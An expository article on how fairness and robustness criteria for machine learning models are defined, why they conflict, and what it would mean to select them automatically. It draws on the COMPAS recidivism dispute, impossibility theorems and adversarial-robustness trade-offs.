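# Automatic selection of fairness and robustness criteria for machine learning models

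## What a criterion function is and what it means to choose one automatically

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit data. A criterion function is a formula that scores that behaviour. Developers use the scores to guide training, choose between trained models, and decide whether the chosen model is good enough to use. Many criterion functions measure accuracy. Fairness criteria compare how a model treats different groups of people, or similar individuals, and robustness criteria measure how well it performs when its inputs change. There are many formulas for both fairness and robustness, and some of them conflict. Automatic selection is the attempt to have a procedure make some or all of the choice among these formulas.

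### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over such a choice concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. For the ProPublica investigation *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) obtained two years of scores through a public records request and checked which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. They counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had such a score.

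Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool was fair by other measures, but later accounts differ on which ones. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, names calibration by group, which requires that defendants with the same score be rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, name predictive parity, which compares the share of people flagged as risky in each group who reoffend. Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness*, name the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random reoffender has a higher score than a random non-reoffender. ProPublica's own figures partly support Northpointe. Among defendants flagged as risky, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended,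 and a measure of ranking accuracy was 62.3 per cent for black defendants and 62.5 per cent for white defendants.

In a later reply, ProPublica attributed the disagreement to differing points of view. Judges, who are the tool's customers, want a score that informs them equally well about everyone, but a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal sees the matter very differently.

Part of the dispute was about the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The dispute also remains, because the two sides used different formulas to score the tool on the same defendants.

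### Loss, metric and criterion

In the usual notation a model $f$ takes the recorded features $X$ of a case (COMPAS uses up to 137 of them) and returns a prediction $\hat Y$ of the true outcome $Y$. A loss $\ell(\hat y, y)$ puts a cost on one prediction, given what turned out to be true. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over the $n$ training cases is as low as the procedure can make it:

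$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

*Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, derives the best possible prediction rule. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the rule predicts "positive" whenever the probability of a positive outcome exceeds one half. If one error is worse than the other, the threshold moves. Suppose a county decides that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is four times as bad as releasing someone who will. The threshold then rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The county could not have derived the ratio of four from arrest records, however many it had.

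A metric scores the model as a whole, usually on cases it did not see in training. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the familiar metric, but it can mislead. In an example from the same chapter, a classifier that predicts for every person that they will not die in traffic next year is almost always right but has no value for assessing risk. "Criterion function" covers both metrics and losses averaged over data, since the question of who picks the formula arises for both.

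Fairness criteria have two main uses. An auditor can apply one to a finished system, as ProPublica did, or a developer can build one into training as a constraint, so that the procedure searches for the lowest loss only among models that satisfy it. Fleisher points out that the auditor treats the criterion as necessary for fairness and the developer treats it as sufficient, and that the literature has counterexamples to both. In his view, a good score is evidence of fairness, and its strength as evidence depends on the case. This seems right, and it raises a problem for automation, because a procedure that optimises the score may improve it without making the model fairer.

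### The fairness criteria, computed on one table

ProPublica published the counts behind its percentages. For the two largest groups they are:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. It is 51.4 per cent for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4 per cent for white defendants (966 of 2,454). Below, $A$ stands for the group and a "positive" is a prediction of rearrest.

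Demographic parity requires the model to label the same share of each group positive:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b).$$

COMPAS labelled 58.8 per cent of black and 34.8 per cent of white defendants higher risk, a gap of 24 points. The formula does not use whether defendants were later rearrested, which appeals to people who distrust the rearrest records. People who trust those records will find it odd, because a tool that predicted rearrests perfectly would still show a gap of 12 points here.

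Taking the difference or the ratio between the groups turns the condition into a criterion function. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, every group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If "low risk" were treated as a job offer, the ratio in Broward County would be 0.63. Castelnovo and colleagues add that people who cite the rule tend to overlook the many exceptions the guidelines allow.

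Equalised odds brings the outcome in. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

The true positive rates are 72.0 per cent (1,369 of 1,901) and 52.3 per cent (505 of 966). The false positive rates, which ProPublica complained about, are 44.8 per cent (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 per cent (349 of 1,488). Some researchers require only one of these two rates to be equal across groups. Both rates depend on $Y$, which in this table records arrests. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) remark in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that arrest records cover only some of the crime that people commit and may reflect biased policing. A tool with equal error rates for arrests could therefore still have unequal error rates for offences.

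Positive predictive value swaps condition and event. Of the people whom the model labelled positive, how many were? Predictive parity requires the same answer for each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b).$$

For COMPAS the values are 63.0 per cent (1,369 of 2,174) and 59.1 per cent (505 of 854).

Calibration extends the idea from a yes-or-no label to a score $S$. A score is calibrated by group if, among the members of each group who receive the score $s$, the share of true positives is $s$:

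$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s.$$

A weaker version, which Fleisher prefers, requires only that the share be the same in every group, whatever it is. Two labels allow a crude check of this. Among defendants labelled "higher risk", 63.0 per cent of black defendants and 59.1 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Among those labelled "low risk", the rates were 35.0 and 28.8 per cent. These rates are close to calibrated, but not quite. Near-calibration is not much of an achievement, because, as *Classification* explains, ordinary training for accuracy often produces it without any attention to fairness.

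A defender of COMPAS can therefore cite a gap of 4 points from this table, a critic can cite one of 21, and both figures are correct. The same conflict arises with other imperfect tools, which generally cannot satisfy all these criteria at once when base rates differ.

Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, and requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Formally, the distance between two people's predictions may not exceed a constant $L$ times the distance between their features. The distance between features is hard to define because someone has to decide which differences between two defendants matter. Castelnovo and colleagues consider that almost as tricky as defining fairness itself.

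### The robustness criteria

Deployed models often receive inputs that differ from their training data. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes adversarial changes, which someone makes deliberately to mislead the model, from non-adversarial ones, such as sensor noise, image compression, lighting and weather.

For adversarial changes the standard criterion is the worst case over small alterations of the input:

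$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(X+\delta), Y)\right].$$

For each case one searches for the alteration $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that does the most damage, records the loss there, and averages over cases. For noise and weather, where nobody is trying to do harm, an average over a list $C$ of corruptions makes more sense:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} P(f(c(X)) \ne Y).$$

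Here $c$ might be fog or blur of a particular strength.

Worst-group error is the error rate of the group on which the model does worst:

$$\max_{g} P(f(X) \ne Y \mid G=g).$$

Worst-group accuracy is used to catch shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. In the Waterbirds photographs, a common test set, most waterbirds appear against water, and a model that has learned to recognise water will fail on the few that stand on land. The criterion measures accuracy only on the examples of each group that happen to be in the test set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the original photographs, then lost about 34.7 per cent when the mix of birds within the smallest group changed.

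In Broward County, COMPAS was wrong about 36.2 per cent of black defendants and 33.0 per cent of white defendants. Its worst-group error is therefore 36.2 per cent, and the racial gap that started the dispute is almost absent from these error rates.

The last of the main robustness criteria is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean of the worst tail of losses. *Just Train Twice* (2021) writes it as a reweighting of the training cases:

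$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad q_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1,\ \ q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The weights are chosen to make the weighted average loss as large as possible, but the cap keeps them from concentrating on one case, so the result is the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$. For example, if ten cases have losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, their mean is 1.4. With $\alpha = 0.2$, no case may have a weight above one half, so the two worst cases share all the weight and the CVaR is 5. With $\alpha = 1$, the CVaR equals the mean. When $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the cases, the CVaR is also an upper bound on the worst group's average loss, even if the groups are unknown.

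The order in which a criterion combines losses and measures tail risk matters, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares several orders. If the tail risk is computed for each kind of case and then averaged, a good tail for one kind can offset a bad one for another. Pooling all the losses before taking the tail prevents this. A third option is to average the losses within each subgroup and take the tail across subgroups, which also serves as a fairness criterion. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits this idea to Williamson and Menon, who in 2019 proposed CVaR, the worst average loss of any subgroup of a given size, as a notion of fairness.

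Each of these formulas is incomplete until somebody specifies $\varepsilon$, the list of corruptions, the groups or $\alpha$, and changing that choice changes the criterion.

### Three tasks that go by one name

Automating fairness or robustness can mean automating any of three tasks. Model search is finding the model that scores best on a given criterion. Weight setting is deciding how much each of several given criteria should count. Criterion choice is deciding which formulas to use as criteria. Only the automation of criterion choice should be called automatic selection of criteria, but systems that do one of the other two tasks are often described in ways that suggest they choose criteria.

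Model search, which the field calls automated machine learning (AutoML), is largely solved, at least in the sense that working software for it exists. Weerts and colleagues describe a basic AutoML system as one that takes in a dataset and a metric, tries many combinations of algorithm and settings, and returns the one that does best on the metric. Most such systems accept whatever metric the user supplies. Weerts and colleagues worry that users may come to expect that the system also "optimizes for the right objective almost automatically".

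Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give that expectation some support in *FairAgent*. They present an automated system, built on a large language model, which they say removes the need for deep technical expertise. It inspects a dataset, proposes sensitive attributes and a fairness metric, and trains a model to match. But the user accepts the proposed metric or picks another, and decides how large a gap to tolerate. The experiments cover demographic parity and equalised odds, mostly at a threshold of 0.05 that the researchers chose, and the system lands within about 0.005 of the thresholds it is given. These results show that the system is good at finding models close to a given threshold, but the experiments do not test whether the proposed metric was right for the data.

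Weight setting can look even more like criterion choice. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, let a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, search for half an hour at a time for whole pipelines that minimise

$$0.8 \times \text{performance error} + 0.2 \times \text{unfairness}.$$

Unfairness is the unweighted average of three gaps: demographic parity, equalised odds, and the area between the groups' ROC curves. Each gap therefore carries about 7 per cent of the total weight, compared with 40 per cent for each of the two performance measures. On average, fairness improved by 14.5 per cent and predictive performance fell by 9.4 per cent. The total weight of 0.8 on performance was chosen because it gave the best trade-off in preliminary experiments, but judging which trade-off is best already requires a view on how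 much accuracy to give up for a gain in fairness.

The researchers in that study chose all the criteria by hand. They took three prominent fairness metrics and weighted them equally. They also included the true positive rate among the performance measures because they foresaw that a model could treat all groups alike by labeling everyone negative, which would make it useless. A search procedure that minimized the unfairness score would have had no basis for adding this safeguard, because such a model lowers that score.

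### What "automatic" can mean

Like "choice", the word "automatic" is unclear. In its strictest sense, a program receives the data and returns a criterion without any human input. A FairAgent user who accepts every suggestion comes fairly close to this sense, although the developers decided which metrics the system can offer.

A weaker sense of automatic choice allows human input, so long as a fixed procedure gathers it. The designers decide in advance whom the system will consult, about what, and often how it will combine the answers. *MANILA* (2025), a tool for comparing models and methods of bias correction, takes a modest approach, using a set of questions to help a data scientist find the fairness metrics suited to the case. Awasthi and colleagues more ambitiously propose letting users' complaints decide which criterion to satisfy. Such procedures can be consistent and open to inspection,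 and they may take very little of anyone's time, but the choice of whom to consult is not neutral. A poll of Broward County's judges would probably have favoured predictive parity, while a poll of defendants might well have favoured equal false positive rates.

In the remaining sense, people give input only at the start. They might state an aim, a list of admissible criteria or the relative harm of different errors. The procedure then runs alone, perhaps for years and on data they never saw. The county that considers a wrongful detention four times as bad as a wrongful release could enter that ratio once and leave a program to derive the criterion, retrain the model and apply it to each new year's defendants. Nobody would have to review the ratio again, even if the county later replaced detention with community service and a false alarm became much less harmful.

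## Requirements that cannot all be met at once

Some pairs of fairness criteria are easy to satisfy together, but several of the best-known ones are incompatible for any realistic tool, however much data its developers have. A county that cannot decide between two criteria may therefore be unable to get a tool that meets both.

### Chouldechova's identity

The simplest proof needs only counting. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links a group's base rate $p$ to its positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Take a group of $N$ people. It contains $pN$ actual positives, and the model correctly labels $\text{TPR} \cdot pN$ of them positive. Since a share PPV of all positive labels is correct, each correct label comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false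 positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ actual negatives gives the rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, and a model achieves a PPV of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. In the first group, it correctly identifies 300 of the 500 actual positives and wrongly labels 100 of the 500 actual negatives as positive, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In the second group, it correctly identifies 150 of the 250 actual positives and wrongly labels 50 of the 750 actual negatives as positive, a rate of 6.7 per cent. The model meets two fairness criteria exactly, equal PPV and equal TPR, but its false positive rate is three times as high in the first group as in the second.

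The developer could instead equalise the error rates by letting the second group's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent. The model would then wrongly label 150 of that group's 750 negatives as positive, as many people as it correctly labels positive. Its PPV in the group would fall from 75 to 50 per cent, making a positive label less reliable there than in the first group.

A tool can have the same PPV, TPR and false positive rate in two groups if their base rates are equal or if it never raises a false alarm, since a PPV of 1 makes both false positive rates zero. COMPAS met neither condition. Even if its PPV and TPR for white defendants had matched those for black defendants, its false positive rate would have been 44.8 per cent for black defendants and 27.5 per cent for white defendants.

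### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probability scores. A score can satisfy three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within each group. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same of people who turn out negative.

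Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive this from averages alone. Let $u$ be the average score of actual positives and $v$ that of actual negatives. Balance makes $u$ and $v$ the same in groups $a$ and $b$, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p_a = p_a u + (1-p_a)v, \qquad p_b = p_b u + (1-p_b)v.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(u - v)$. If the base rates differ, $u - v$ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every actual positive must have a score of 1 and every actual negative a score of 0.

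The exception for equal base rates guarantees only that one score works, the common base rate given to everybody, which is useless for telling people apart. The theorem also applies regardless of how the scores are produced. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a judge who estimates risks from experience faces the same limits as an algorithm.

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict too when base rates differ. This matters in practice because many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). Matsui Smola and Smola put a price on combining the two criteria. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the groups' selection rates, and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates. Then in each group

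$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}.$$

The left side measures how informative the labels are. In the example, both groups have a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and the model selects 40 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. With equal error rates and labels this informative, the gap cannot be smaller than these 10 points. Closing it requires unequal error rates or less informative labels.

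A selection procedure may not be able to avoid these choices by checking a long list of criteria that do not conflict. The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola shows that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and fail a further one. Each criterion measures the difference between the groups in one direction, so any part of the difference that the list misses can supply another criterion. The theorem counts any statistical difference between the groups' recorded features as a failure, even one that no member of either group would complain about. A short list could therefore still be adequate if it covered the differences that matter, but someone would have to know which those are.

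### Whether near-equality is good enough

Courts and banks do not need rates to match exactly, so Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allow false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values to differ slightly between groups. They considered every rate in steps of one hundredth and used a solver to list the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. The solver found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions wherever base rates differed by less than 20 points, particularly if both were near one half.

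They then took five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and American census data, with 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute. For each combination, they checked whether labelling some set of records of a given size as positive would keep all three rates nearly equal. They capped the PPV at 70 per cent so that near-perfect prediction could not be what made the rates equal. Such a set existed for at least one size in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three exceptions was the comparison of rural and urban candidates in the German examination, who had base rates of 27.0 and 8.6 per cent. The base rates of racial groups in the travel-time data differed by more, 20.6 points, but they were closer to one half, and sets of 5 to 55 per cent of the records worked.

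This is good evidence that the identity permits a compromise, but weaker evidence that a developer can find one, because the optimiser had access to the true outcomes when it picked the records. Bell and colleagues argue that a model could reproduce any such set, if only by memorising which records belong to it, but they do not explain how to train a model to find one from people's features.

A tolerance measured in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. In the worked example, if the true positive rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent in both groups and the PPV stays at 75 per cent, the false positive rates fall to 6.7 and 2.2 per cent. They are now within five points of each other, but one is still three times the other. Bell and colleagues find that fair sets are easier to find when a programme can select only a few people, and they attribute this to the higher PPV of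 a short list. Part of the reason is probably also that a short list pushes false positive rates towards zero and false negative rates towards 100 per cent in every group, which leaves little room for either rate to differ by many points between groups.

For calibrated scores the outlook is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximate satisfaction of their three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The algebra above shows how approximately. If a score is calibrated and the averages $u$ and $v$ may each differ between the groups by up to $\gamma$, then in either group

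$$u - v \ge 1 - \frac{\gamma}{|p_a - p_b|}.$$

To meet all three conditions within a tolerance of five points when base rates are ten points apart, a tool must score actual positives at least 0.5 higher on average than actual negatives. If each of the two COMPAS labels in Broward County were treated as a score equal to the rearrest rate of the black defendants who received it, the average scores of those who were rearrested and those who were not would differ by about 0.08. A tool with such a small difference cannot come close to meeting all three conditions.

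One can also relax a criterion by replacing it with a weaker one. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. This helps anyone who wanted calibration only for the properties that Spanning keeps, but people who wanted a score of 0.7 to mean a 70 per cent chance for everybody still face the conflict with equalised odds.

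### Whether fairness requires the criteria

The theorems are alarming only if fairness requires the criteria that they set against each other. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it does not, with one possible exception. In his example each person gets a coin at random, then goes at random to room A or room B. Every coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above one half. Suppose the coins fall in exactly the expected proportions:

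| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score, heads people | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails people | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

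Nobody could predict these coins better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it seems absurd to call it unfair to the people in room B. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, including equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. The violations occur even though the base rates are equal, because room A happens to contain clear cases and room B borderline ones.

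Hedden's argument against strict necessity works, since one counterexample is enough. He limits it to predictions that are unfair to individuals because of their group, and leaves open what makes a decision unfair. He accepts that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and affect people's features. He also accepts that a violated criterion may still be some evidence of unfairness, which is close to Fleisher's position.

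Critics have attacked both the coin example and the exception for calibration. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One large difference between the cases is that the coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in the features somebody chose to collect. Different features would give the same defendant a different score, which might be equally well calibrated. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* denies that even calibration is necessary for fairness. It argues that we do not treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias and have no good reason to judge algorithms differently.

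Calibration would also make a poor sole criterion for an automatic procedure. A tool that gave every black defendant in Broward County a score of 0.514 and every white defendant 0.394 would be perfectly calibrated by race, even though it used nothing except race. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient and suggests that fairness may also require ignoring group membership. But he shows that these two requirements can conflict too, using a version of his coin example in which the coins have no labels. If we know only that coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and coins in room B a 0.3 chance, a score must depend on the room to be calibrated.

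Hedden's argument therefore rebuts the claim that biased predictions are inevitable, but it leaves most of the county's problem unsolved. A false alarm can put a harmless person in jail even when the prediction was fair. Hedden suggests that the remedy may lie in how the county uses the score, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but a county that does this must again decide which error rates to bring closer together across groups.

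### Accuracy against robustness

Robustness criteria conflict for another reason, which is that a feature can be useful for prediction and easy to tamper with. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built the standard example. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A strong feature $x_1$ agrees with the label with probability $p \ge 0.5$, and $d$ weak features each lean slightly towards it:

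$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Each weak feature is a normal variable with variance 1 and a tiny mean $\eta y$, so alone it barely helps predict the label. But the average of $d = 10{,}000$ such features with $\eta = 0.03$ has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99 per cent of the time. If $p = 0.95$, the strong feature matches it only 95 per cent of the time.

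An adversary who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of these features then points to the wrong label more than 99 per cent of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from $+1$ into $-1$, so a model that uses only that feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy under attack.

No cleverer mixture of the features escapes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

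$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see why, let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered cases where the strong feature is right, and $\beta$ its error rate on those where the strong feature is wrong. Its overall error is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, which is at most $\delta$. After the attack, a case whose strong feature was right looks exactly like an unaltered case of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets the attacked case right only when it would get the unaltered one wrong, which happens at rate $\beta$. By the same reasoning, it gets the remaining attacked cases right at rate $\alpha$. Its robust accuracy is then $p\beta + (1-p)\alpha$, and because $p$ is at least one half, this is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the overall error.

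With $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the standard error rate. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent standard accuracy has at most 76 per cent. More data would not help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly.

The same pattern appears with real images, but less starkly. Tsipras and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 92.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging alterations it can find, raised accuracy under attack to 41.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6 per cent. With very few training images,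 adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but this benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

A robustness requirement must also specify which changes to the input a model should withstand. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, reuse the strong and weak features to compare two adversaries. One may change every feature a little, while the other may make changes that total at most 2, spread across many features or concentrated in a few. The first defeats any model that depends on the weak features. The second can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but it hardly affects the sum of 10,000 weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier has an average error below one half against the two adversaries, so none does better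 than always answering $+1$. They prove nearly the same result for small changes to every feature combined with small rotations and shifts of an image.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, separate models trained against two adversaries reached 71.0 and 66.2 per cent accuracy, each under the attack it was trained against. A single model could therefore reach 66.2 per cent at best if the attacker may pick the worse attack for each image. The best single model reached 61.1 per cent. Another model, trained against pixel changes and rotations, reached 65.7 per cent when the attacker had to pick one of them, but only 56.0 per cent when the attacker could blend them. So a developer who defends against two threats has still not dealt with mixtures of them.

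The size of the allowed change creates a further conflict. A robust model should give the same answer after a small alteration, but some small alterations change the correct answer, as when one pen stroke turns a 1 into a 7. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) addresses this problem. If two images with different true labels lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, a model that gives one answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the first image must be wrong about at least one of them. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes the robustness criterion look stricter, but past some point a model can meet it only by misclassifying some images. Tsipras and colleagues produced very large alterations for display, but considered training against changes of that size impossible because they could truly change what an image showed.

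Robustness can also differ between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu and colleagues describe a conflict between adversarial robustness and equal accuracy across classes. Suppose photographs of cats lie close to photographs of dogs, and photographs of cars lie far from both. An adversary limited to small changes can then make the model misclassify many cats but hardly any cars. Training against that adversary protects the cars with little loss of accuracy, but makes it harder for the model to tell cats from dogs. Equal robust accuracy may then be attainable only by making the model worse at cars. An average over all classes would hide this problem, which is why Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, suggest the stricter goal of preserving accuracy in each class separately.

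### Whether the data or the training methods are to blame

Yang and colleagues dispute that real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In four standard datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), while attackers in the usual experiments may change each value by at most 0.031. Results for the other datasets were similar after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

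If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the nearest class. Changing an image by less than $r$ leaves it closest to its own class, so the classifier's output stays the same. This theorem does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because normal distributions are unbounded and the two classes therefore overlap. Their bound also requires an adversary who can shift each weak feature by the full distance between the two classes' means, whereas the usual attacks on photographs are much smaller than the distances between classes.

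The weak point is the claim that this classifier "exists", because it needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, including those nobody has taken. A finite collection may also look well separated only because images close to another class are rare. Yang and colleagues present their measurements as evidence about these test sets and do not infer perfect accuracy in general. They do have evidence that training is at fault, because their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network failed to generalise. It classified 99.8 per cent of unaltered training images correctly but 83.5 per cent of new ones, and under attack the difference was almost 50 percentage points.

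With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, one robust training method improved from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent accuracy under attack on photographs of house numbers, and its standard accuracy rose to 94.1 per cent. Both criteria improved, so the earlier models had not reached the limit set by the data. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack was 52.3 per cent, with a standard accuracy of 84.7 per cent. Ordinary training achieved a standard accuracy of 93.8 per cent, so most of the loss in standard accuracy remained.

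Most of the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy remains in recent work. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) presents a method that reaches 82.6 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.0 per cent under a strong set of attacks. It also reports that training a rival method against larger alterations to the images raised robust accuracy from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent but lowered standard accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent, an exchange few developers would accept. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle, although it reports that extra unlabelled data makes better combinations possible.

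The theory is also unsettled. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) again asks whether robustness must reduce accuracy, and cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both robust and accurate. If so, a larger or better-designed network could recover the accuracy. The evidence on photographs supports Yang and colleagues on what is possible in principle, but six years after their paper, training methods still do not achieve it.

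### Which conflicts better data or methods can remove

No training method can produce a score that is both calibrated and balanced when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, because the two requirements are then mathematically incompatible. Better data can change these conditions. More informative features bring a tool closer to perfect prediction, and more accurate records may change the base rates, for instance if heavier policing has inflated one group's rearrests. Altering the dataset to make the base rates equal is no substitute for better data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that when Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise them, the usual measures suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

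The conflict between ignoring small changes and noticing important ones is also mathematical, but it arises only when the allowed change, $\varepsilon$, is large compared with the distance between classes. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ can avoid the conflict, but it gives up protection against stronger attacks.

Current training methods seem to be what keeps models from being both accurate and robust on photographs at the usual attack sizes. It is less clear whether they also cause the conflict between robustness to different types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility proof concerns artificial data. Their CIFAR-10 models trained on two attacks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, so at least part of the shortfall on new images is a failure to generalise, which more data or a better method might fix. Those scores don't show how much of the shortfall would remain.

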